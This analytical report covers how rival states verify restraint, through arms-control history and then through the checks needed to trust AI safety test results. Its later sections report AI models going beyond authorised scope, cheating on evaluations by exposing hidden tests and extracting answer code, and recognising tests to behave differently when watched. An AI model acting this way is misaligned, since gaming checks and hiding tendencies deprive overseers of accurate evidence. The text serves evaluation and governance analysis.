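In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement on restraint between countries lasts only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As this response window shrinks, countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs one country more than that country gains from cooperating. In an example where the leader starts with a 12-month window, voluntary cooperation can last through month 18.9. Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments can make cooperation last longer. Between equally capable countries, an agreement fails if a lead shorter than a critical length would be decisive.

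This adds a condition that does not apply to Fudenberg and Koh's competitors, because neither can win so completely that the other's response stops mattering. A state that discovered cheating within a month would still be too late to stop its rival if it needed a year to catch up and the rival needed only six months to win.

### What people did when they could see each other

In the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players had almost complete information about their opponents. Each could see the other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The 338 participants played in 172 pairs and made 2,888 choices after the first round. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so races averaged nine rounds and nobody could plan a surprise for a known last round.

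The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them. In each round, a safe choice earned 1 point against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a player who had been unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had been unsafe less often.

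Over nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe option would earn 59 points each. Two who never chose it would average 27 points in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. But a player who made just one unsafe choice could beat an opponent who was always safe, and would average about 99 points even in the 90% version. Players in the riskier versions therefore had good reason to want joint restraint but were also strongly tempted to break it.

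Players often chose the unsafe option in all three versions. The researchers' planned comparison, between the 60% and 90% versions, found that making the unsafe option much more dangerous had no measurable effect. The clearest pattern was retaliation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen the safe option, the odds of switching were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen the unsafe one.

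Self-enforcing restraint relies on retaliation, but in this experiment retaliation mostly spread unsafe play rather than deterring it. In the researchers' model of the game, only the 90% version clearly favours a player who starts safely and then copies the opponent. In the other versions, that player does worse than one who starts with an unsafe choice. Governments might do better than strangers who play for a few rounds and cannot talk. Both players in every pair could also see everything, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been even more reckless with less information.

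### What binding rules would add

Gan uses an illustrative scenario with three laboratories to show roughly how much restraint a common rule could achieve. The risky period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that set the same research share for all of them, at the level that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%, or to 4% if each also had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety. A milder rule that could delay them by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

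If only one laboratory slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would bring.

But each laboratory in Gan's model chooses a fixed research share once and cannot react to the others. The comparison therefore shows how much a common rule adds to restraint that does not depend on others holding back too. Such a rule would probably add less to the arrangement in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each side holds back only as long as the other does. A common rule also needs monitoring, because a laboratory that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning.

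In Gan's model, one form of disclosure works as well as the rule limiting laboratories' speed. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. None could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Because each laboratory's research would also advance everyone else's systems, the laboratory would take account of all the danger it created, not just its own share.

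This seems to contradict the earlier finding that sharing the details of a system can tempt a laggard to gamble. But Gan assumes complete and immediate publication, which leaves no laggard. Partial or delayed publication would bring back part of the race. A laboratory that withheld its findings long enough to gain a six-month lead would multiply its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who would receive the findings without publishing their own.

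Rival states would find it very hard to meet these conditions. A state with more chips could still finish first using the same findings, and each state would gain by keeping its best result secret. They would need a way to enforce publication, which might be as difficult as enforcing a limit on the pace of development.

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a weaker form of binding. Developers choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely, and those who sign and then break it face sanctions. In the model, this works better than punishing all risk-taking, which can hold back beneficial development. A similar arrangement between states might make an agreement easier to reach because each state would choose its own obligations, but someone would still have to punish a state that broke its commitment.

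*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies computer agents that can commit to revealing private information only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions, such as a commitment to use the information as agreed. This would protect a state whose rival could otherwise exploit proof of its weakness or fear, as in the earlier examples. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach outcomes without a mediator that no alternative would improve for everyone. Governments cannot inspect each other's intentions as these agents inspect each other's programs, so they would first have to find another way to make the conditions binding.

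## What happened when rival states disclosed without a binding treaty?

Rival governments have several times shown each other evidence about dangerous weapons without a treaty requiring it. Five cases between 1962 and 2003 are documented well enough to examine what a state showed, whether its rival could check it, what the rival concluded and what changed afterwards. Two of these cases involved some binding obligation. A treaty already banned biological weapons when states began to declare their laboratories, but nobody had the power to inspect the laboratories. The United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to make its declarations.

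### Nuclear locks and laboratory visits

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. American scientists described the idea to Soviet colleagues at private conferences. In December 1962, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, discussed the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan.

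The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), compares this with later American dealings with China and Pakistan, and bases his explanation on the complexity of the technology. An engineer can understand a simple coded lock from a short description and test a copy on his own weapons, so he doesn't have to trust the rival who described it. Later locks were deep inside the warhead and disabled it after several wrong codes. Helping another country install one could expose how either side's warheads worked. Ding argues that sharing complex safety technologies requires longer and closer contact between specialists, because much of the necessary knowledge is hard to write down.

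Contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists grew out of exchanges in basic physics. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, hosted a Chinese scientific delegation for two days in July 1978. One of the visitors, Yang Fujia, later invited the laboratory's former director, Harold Agnew, to China. Agnew accepted a second invitation only on the condition that he could see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, and became the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through its tunnels and took rocks home for his old colleagues to analyse.

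The rock was useful because the ground around a nuclear explosion affects the size of the seismic waves that distant instruments record. By letting Agnew take it, China gave the United States a better way to estimate the power of Chinese tests, although no agreement required China to do so.

From 1994, American and Chinese weapons laboratories also exchanged methods for securing and accounting for nuclear material. But the United States declined to give China permissive action links, and the exchange ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker disputes the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly by theft, and he credits cooperation with improving China's nuclear material security. As a former director of Los Alamos, he is not a neutral judge, but he knew many of the people involved.

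The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million over six years helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, much of it on fences, surveillance and training. American officials decided against sharing permissive action links, which lock a weapon against unauthorized use, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officers feared that a foreign lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons, and they were reluctant to show the Americans how or where they used the equipment they received.

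In these exchanges, the rivals mostly shared safety methods and gave little evidence of how safe their weapons were. The receiver could test a method, but the sender usually couldn't confirm that the receiver had adopted it. It is also unclear how much the United States influenced the Soviet use of locks, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep officers from launching weapons without permission. The exchanges didn't slow the competition either, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than two decades after McNaughton's speech.

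RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case to AI. It recommends building contacts between experts early, since later cooperation may depend on them. But it warns that helping make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests that incident reporting and risk management might be safer topics than technical methods. This only partly fits Ding's argument. Incident reports are easier to share than safety techniques, but if the most important techniques are complex, experts who have discussed only procedures may not know each other well enough to share those techniques later.

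### Seismometers beside the test sites

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. The evidence was uncertain. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990) reports that estimates made from outside the Soviet Union in 1974 could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

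On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and puts the group's first-year cost at $2.4 million.

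The Soviet government had political reasons to agree. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1985 and wanted the United States to stop too. On 9 July 1986, a secret resolution of the CPSU Central Committee, *On building seismic stations* (1986), backed the project and ordered publicity for it, including an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. American researchers set up the first station the same day (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). The Soviet Union was choosing what to show and hoping to persuade, but its wish for publicity was no reason to doubt the recordings, because the instruments were American and Americans helped to run them.

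The Soviet government also decided when the Americans could record. Gorbachev ended the moratorium after an American test in February 1987, and the Soviet authorities then ordered the stations switched off before every Soviet test. Cochran asked Gorbachev to let them keep running, but the Soviet government refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The Americans could therefore use the stations to confirm that the Soviet Union was keeping its moratorium, but not to measure the tests that followed it.

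Even the order to switch off the stations was informative. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon* reports that an NRDC lawyer predicted a test within days because the Soviet authorities had just told the group to shut down its equipment, as they had before every earlier test that year. The Americans knew that the stations had been working and who had stopped them, so they could interpret the gap in the data far more easily than silence from a state that might never have collected any evidence.

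The project also helped indirectly to settle the argument about past tests. *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history based on technical reports and interviews with participants, explains that seismic waves lose less strength in the rock of eastern Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced waves more than twice as large as an equally powerful American one at the same distance. If wave size were proportional to explosive power (a simplification), a legal Soviet test of 100 kilotons would have looked like an illegal one of 200 to anyone who used Nevada as the standard.

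The researchers could study the rock without recording a nuclear test. They used distant earthquakes, mining blasts and their own chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations, 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site, could reliably detect an explosion of about 10 tons, 1/15,000 of the treaty limit, and locate it to within 3 to 5 kilometres.

In 1988, each government went further and let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Soviet Union also revealed the power of five earlier tests. By 1990, according to Cochran, recordings from inside the country had cut the uncertainty in estimates of the power of Soviet tests to about 15%. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the tests in Kazakhstan had never broken the 150-kiloton limit. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already found Soviet testing consistent with compliance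 in May 1988, before the joint measurements.

Participants interviewed by Amramina and Pilipenko said that specialists in both countries already knew most of the results, including the difference between the two kinds of rock. Before the project, officials could pick the expert whose opinion suited them, but a public demonstration made that harder. Soviet censors had earlier cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals before the journals reached Soviet libraries, even when the articles supported the Soviet government by arguing that there had been no violations.

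The American government was slow to change its position. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations around the Nevada test site only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring system, which required a cable close to the bomb. The Soviet Union declined, so its scientists had to choose the station sites from a distance. The House of Representatives reacted sooner, voting in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC attributed the vote to the project's impression on moderate members. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate two months later.

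By 1990, the private project had become part of official verification. The American government took over the funding in 1988, after the Soviet Academy and NRDC had agreed to move the stations away from the test site. In June 1990, the two countries signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. The protocol allowed on-site inspections of large tests and named three Soviet seismic stations that the United States could use. Two of them, at Obninsk and Arti, had started under the NRDC agreement. The United States ratified the treaty later that year.

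It is hard to say how much of this the scientists caused. Gorbachev wanted agreements with the United States anyway, and the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 had made Soviet talk of nuclear danger more convincing. Cochran, who helped create the project and had an interest in its reputation, also thought verification could be used to delay a ban. He told the Senate that the Reagan administration had insisted on its own measuring method to head off a complete test ban. He quoted a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who had written that time spent on monitoring techniques made a ban easier to resist. If Cochran was right, better evidence removed one objection to a ban without persuading the people who had raised it, because they had raised it in order to keep testing.

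### The reciprocal cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and destroy them, about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. He also promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on it. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar pledges and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

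Gorbachev announced Soviet nuclear cuts eight days after Bush announced American ones in September 1991. The treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate. Bush chose not to seek a treaty this time because Soviet authority was collapsing after a failed coup in August, and he wanted the weapons back in secure storage before anyone lost control of them. Short-range weapons were the most worrying, since the Soviet army had spread thousands of them across several republics that were about to become independent.

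Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to prove what it had done. Governments that had American weapons on their soil could see them leave, and intelligence agencies could follow some of the Soviet trains and depots. But warheads are small, and no inspector counted how many the Soviet Union had at the start or how many it destroyed. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ranged from about 13,000 tactical warheads to more than 21,000, so even an accurate report that Russia had destroyed half of them would have left the number remaining uncertain by several thousand.

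Each government believed the other enough to continue its own withdrawals. Russia had moved the tactical weapons from the other republics to its own territory by mid-1992, and Bush announced that July that the United States had finished its withdrawals. Together the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty, probably faster than a treaty would have allowed. Gallagher recalls in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that in the 1990s many former supporters of treaties came to think that voluntary transparency and joint security projects could reduce nuclear dangers faster than long negotiations and fights over ratification.

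The initiatives resemble the situations described earlier in which restraint needs no enforcement. Nuclear artillery had lost most of its purpose for the United States after Germany reunited and Soviet troops began to leave central Europe. Both governments thought the risk of a warhead being stolen outweighed the value of keeping it in the field. Neither had much to gain by cheating, so they didn't need much proof of each other's compliance.

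That changed as relations worsened. American officials complained in the 2000s that Russia had not kept all its promises, and Russia denied it. Neither side could settle the dispute, because they had no agreed counts and no right to inspect. Western estimates now put Russia's stockpile at well over a thousand tactical warheads and the United States' at about 200. A treaty might also have broken down, as several others between the two countries did, but it would have left a record of what each side had destroyed.

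### Declarations about germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986, its members agreed to send one another annual reports on, among other things, laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991, they extended the reports to cover vaccine factories, defensive research and past weapons programmes. The members regard the reports as a political duty, but nobody checks whether they are true or penalises a state that fails to send one.

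Only about 70 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 165 members submitted a report in 2011, and roughly 100 of 185 did so in 2023. A missing report is usually weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many of the states that don't report have no advanced laboratories and few officials to fill in the forms. As with missing test results, a state with something to hide can therefore skip its report without drawing much suspicion.

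The Soviet Union submitted reports starting with the first round in 1987. At the time it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By listing real laboratories without mentioning their weapons work, the reports helped to give a false picture of what the laboratories did.

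Soviet officials had also used detailed medical evidence to mislead American scientists. In 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States with clinical details, and persuaded several American experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk, and in 1994 he and his colleagues reported in *Science* that the anthrax had come from the laboratory. Most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of it on a single day.

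In 1988, the Americans had no access to the city and could examine only what the doctors had brought. The later team, which did have access, interviewed families, mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and compared the map with weather records that had already existed in 1988.

Western governments learned of the wider programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, rather than from a report. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev in private and sent experts to several Soviet laboratories in January 1991. The visitors saw much that supported Pasechnik's account, which their hosts denied. Russia admitted to the programme in its 1992 declaration, after Yeltsin came to power. Later that year, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia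 never opened its military biological laboratories.

The declarations gave honest states a regular way to explain their defensive research, and a false declaration gave investigators something specific to disprove. But they did not expose the Soviet programme or lead to a system of inspections. Members spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and put American military and commercial secrets at risk.

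### Why Iraq could not prove that its weapons were gone

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Economic sanctions would remain until it complied. Iraq's first declaration admitted to chemical weapons and missiles but falsely denied having a biological weapons programme or trying to build a nuclear bomb.

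That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared. This was a serious mistake because it destroyed evidence along with the weapons. Inspectors could count the more than 38,000 chemical munitions whose destruction they supervised. For the weapons destroyed in secret, they had only Iraq's word, incomplete documents and fragments dug out of the ground.

Iraq changed its account whenever outsiders found something new. It did not admit to producing biological agents for weapons until July 1995, after inspectors had traced large imports of the material used to grow bacteria. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents at a farm and claimed that Kamel had hidden them. The inspectors could answer many questions from the documents, but they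 now had proof that Iraq had withheld them for four years, which gave them less reason to think they had seen everything.

Iraq went on restricting access to sites connected with the regime's security, and the inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002. On 7 December, Iraq submitted a declaration of nearly 12,000 pages, most of which repeated earlier material. The inspectors found no banned stockpiles in more than 700 inspections before the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country under occupation and reported in 2004 that it had found no such stockpiles either.

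Iraq obstructed inspectors who could have confirmed that it had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it feared for the regime's survival. The United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow, and inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have shown how he protected himself. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's security services. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam also wanted to hide his weakness from Iran.

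Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Until 1995, Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme as well as protecting its leader, and outsiders could not tell the two motives apart. Because Iraq had lied in the early years, its later obstruction also looked worse than it was.

How much suspicion a refusal should raise depends on how likely an innocent state would be to refuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government is 80% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. Inspectors search half of the possible hiding places, chosen at random, and find nothing, so the estimate should fall to 67%. Iraq then refuses access to the other half. If an innocent Iraq would be as likely to refuse as a guilty one, because it fears spies, the estimate should stay at 67%. But if an innocent Iraq would refuse only a quarter of the time and a guilty one always would,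 the estimate should rise to 89%, which is higher than before the search began.

Iraq disclosed far more than any state in the other cases and faced real penalties for holding back, but this was not enough to prevent war. American leaders might have gone to war whatever the inspectors reported, since some wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. But Iraq's record made it much easier for them to persuade others that he still had the weapons.

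### Comparing the cases

| Case | What a state showed | Could the rival check it? | What the rival concluded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety methods, from 1962 | Locks, and ways to guard weapons and material | The method, yes; its use, rarely | The methods were worth having, but some help might be a trap | Probably fewer accident risks; no limit on weapons |
| Seismic stations, 1986–1990 | Ground recordings near test sites | Yes, but not during Soviet tests in 1987 | Monitoring could work, though some officials resisted | Stations became part of treaty verification |
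| Presidential initiatives, 1991–1992 | Pledges and visible withdrawals | Only in part | The other side probably meant it | Thousands of warheads left service |
| Biological declarations, from 1987 | Lists of laboratories and outbreaks | No | Very little | The Soviet programme continued |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Declarations, documents and partial access | In part | Iraq was still hiding weapons | Much disarmament, but no trust, and then war |

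Only the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives took the place of a treaty, and they did so mainly through a pair of public promises that each side had its own reasons to keep. The seismic stations revived a treaty that had been stalled since 1974. The biological declarations, Iraq's disclosures and the sharing of nuclear locks neither replaced a treaty nor prepared the way for one, though sharing the locks was meant to make the weapons safer and may well have done so.

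Who chose the evidence seems to have mattered more than how much a state disclosed. Three seismic stations that Americans helped to run did more to settle an argument than 12,000 pages that Iraq compiled itself. The Sverdlovsk outbreak looked natural when Soviet doctors selected the facts, but appeared to have a military source once outsiders could collect their own. The 1991 cuts are the exception, and they worked while neither side much wanted the weapons it was giving up.

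These five cases cannot establish a rule. Historians chose them because something memorable happened, and offers that a rival ignored may have left no trace. The cases also aren't independent. The seismic project, the 1991 initiatives and the exposure of the Soviet biological programme all took place within about six years, under Gorbachev or his successor, as the Cold War was ending. Gorbachev's wish for better relations could explain both the disclosures and the restraint that followed. No government in the five cases gave up a weapon that it believed would soon decide the contest.

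## What must a rival be able to check before it believes an AI safety result?

The American seismometers in Kazakhstan recorded a physical event that the Soviet Union could not easily disguise. The result of an AI safety test depends much more on the testers' choices, including which version of the model they use, what tools they give it and how they score its answers.

Most safety results take the form "our model failed to do X in testing". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its users authorised. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. Suppose a government made the same claim about a model that its security agencies use. Its rival would want to know whether the test happened as described and whether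 the result means that the system is safe, since proving the first would not prove the second.

Even a perfect score on a safety test can leave a lot of doubt. A model that goes beyond its scope in 10% of tasks has a 4% chance of getting through 30 independent runs without doing so, and one that does it in 1% of tasks has a 5% chance of getting through 300. At the 1% rate, a government that gave the model 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 100 breaches each day. The rival therefore needs to know how many runs there were, and then it has six things to check.

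| What the rival must check | What a false or empty claim looks like | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Testers examine a mild version while the agencies run another | Putting the same questions to both |
| The test measures X | The tasks are impossible, or the scoring hides what the model did | Full transcripts, and proof that someone can do the tasks |
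| The testers tried hard enough | The model gets poor tools or weak settings | A higher score when the rival's own experts try |
| No bad runs are missing | The report includes only the good ones | Complete logs, computing records and staff interviews |
| The tester is independent | The government picks, pays and can silence the tester | The contract, and a second tester whom the rival picks |
| The result still holds | The model has since changed or gained new tools | Monitoring and repeat tests |

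### Matching the tested model to the one in use

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the most advanced AI companies. It suggests that auditors compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model the company has deployed. For example, they could ask both models the same thousand unusual questions and compare how often each answer comes up. This only works if the auditors can question both models, and a rival can't question a model inside an intelligence agency the way it can a public chatbot.

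The rival also has to know which safeguards were active during the test. If an outside filter blocked every forbidden action, a score of 0% would be evidence about the filter rather than the model. OpenAI specified that Sol ran without production safeguards, so a rival would want to know whether Astra did too. A test without safeguards is a better guide to the worst a system could do, but a worse guide to how it will behave in normal use.

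Some published results can't be matched to any model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. However, CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. Those results may be accurate, but a foreign government can't use them to judge a particular model.

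### Scoring a model that cheats

The nonprofit METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

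| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same data, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Without falsifying a run, a government could publish 11.3 hours to make Sol look weak or 270 hours to impress a rival.

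Cheating should count as a failure when a test measures whether a model can complete long projects as instructed, but as a success when it measures whether the model can get around restrictions that people have set. Reporting that success as a failure would hide the ability the rival is worried about.

How cheating was scored mattered much less for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes under its standard rule and 3 hours 50 minutes with cheating counted as success. A rival that had agreed to a scoring rule for that model would have had little reason to expect the choice of rule to change Sol's result more than twentyfold.

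Faulty tasks can also make a model look weaker than it is. METR found that Codex-Max failed some tasks because they were ambiguous or required tools it did not have, and leaving out seven of them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. A government could fill a test with such tasks and truthfully report that its model failed. Transcripts would show why it failed, and a record of people completing the tasks would show that they were possible. Most of METR's estimates of how long tasks take people come from contractors who did the tasks themselves.

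### Did the testers try hard enough?

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, clearly show the effect of weak elicitation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses, the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

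| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the second harness with no extra reasoning than in the first at maximum effort. A rival can't judge how hard the testers tried from how much they spent, because the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. A government that wanted its model to look weak could truthfully report a score of 17.5%.

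OpenAI had described the same effect for Sol two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even so, many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels each one.

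Changing the software doesn't always make such a difference. METR tried Codex-Max with OpenAI's own coding software and one other alternative, and both seemed to do worse than METR's usual set-up. METR also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A score that has stopped rising as testers add effort is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, though a new technique may raise it further.

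Testers depend on what the developer tells them. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. A hostile government would be less willing to make that assumption, so it would want its own experts to try to make the model do what the developer claims it can't.

### Models that recognise a test

More effort by the testers may not help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of real tasks but never when it detects a test. If it detects four out of five tests, testers will measure a rate of 2%.

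*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and work sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three American companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

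These scores show what models can do when asked directly, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. A model could also hide its ability by answering dishonestly. A poorly matched set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, so a government could make its model look less aware of tests by choosing such questions.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed signs that it suspected a test without prompting. These signs appeared in 6.8% of individual turns, but the model also voiced the suspicion in only 0.3% of turns. A rival that received only the written transcripts would therefore miss most of the suspicion.

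Chinese models can also recognise safety tests. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising the test and adjusting its responses, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reports that Chinese models had scored near zero a few months before.

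It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal signs of awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and otherwise had limited effects. Anthropic also suggested an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, which would help it in real use too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effects differed in size and direction between models, and another in which adding or removing stated suspicions barely changed the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined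 to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On OpenAI's own test, the rate of misbehaviour then fell from 48% for Sol to 0% for Astra. A better-behaved model would produce that result, but so would a model that recognised the test and hid its tendencies. To tell the two apart, a rival would need to examine the model's internal activity or see how it behaves in real work, and a government would be reluctant to allow either.

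### Missing runs and dependent testers

A genuine result can be almost worthless if the rival doesn't know what else the state tried, as in the example of one pass picked from ten hidden tests. Excluding runs for an honest reason can also distort a result. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and its estimate was six times as high as under the standard rule. The states would therefore need to agree on the rules for excluding runs before anyone saw the results.

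Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors look for missing results by repeating some of the company's own tests, sampling its logs at random and comparing its private documents with its public ones. They also recommend compute accounting, which tracks the use of computing power to look for large unexplained runs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors do. That rule might be too harsh between states, because a government with a safe model could still refuse access for fear of spies, which was part of Iraq's reason for refusing.

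Testers may not be free to report everything they find. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The arrangement was still useful because METR could publish an unflattering account of Sol's cheating and disclose the limits on what it could report.

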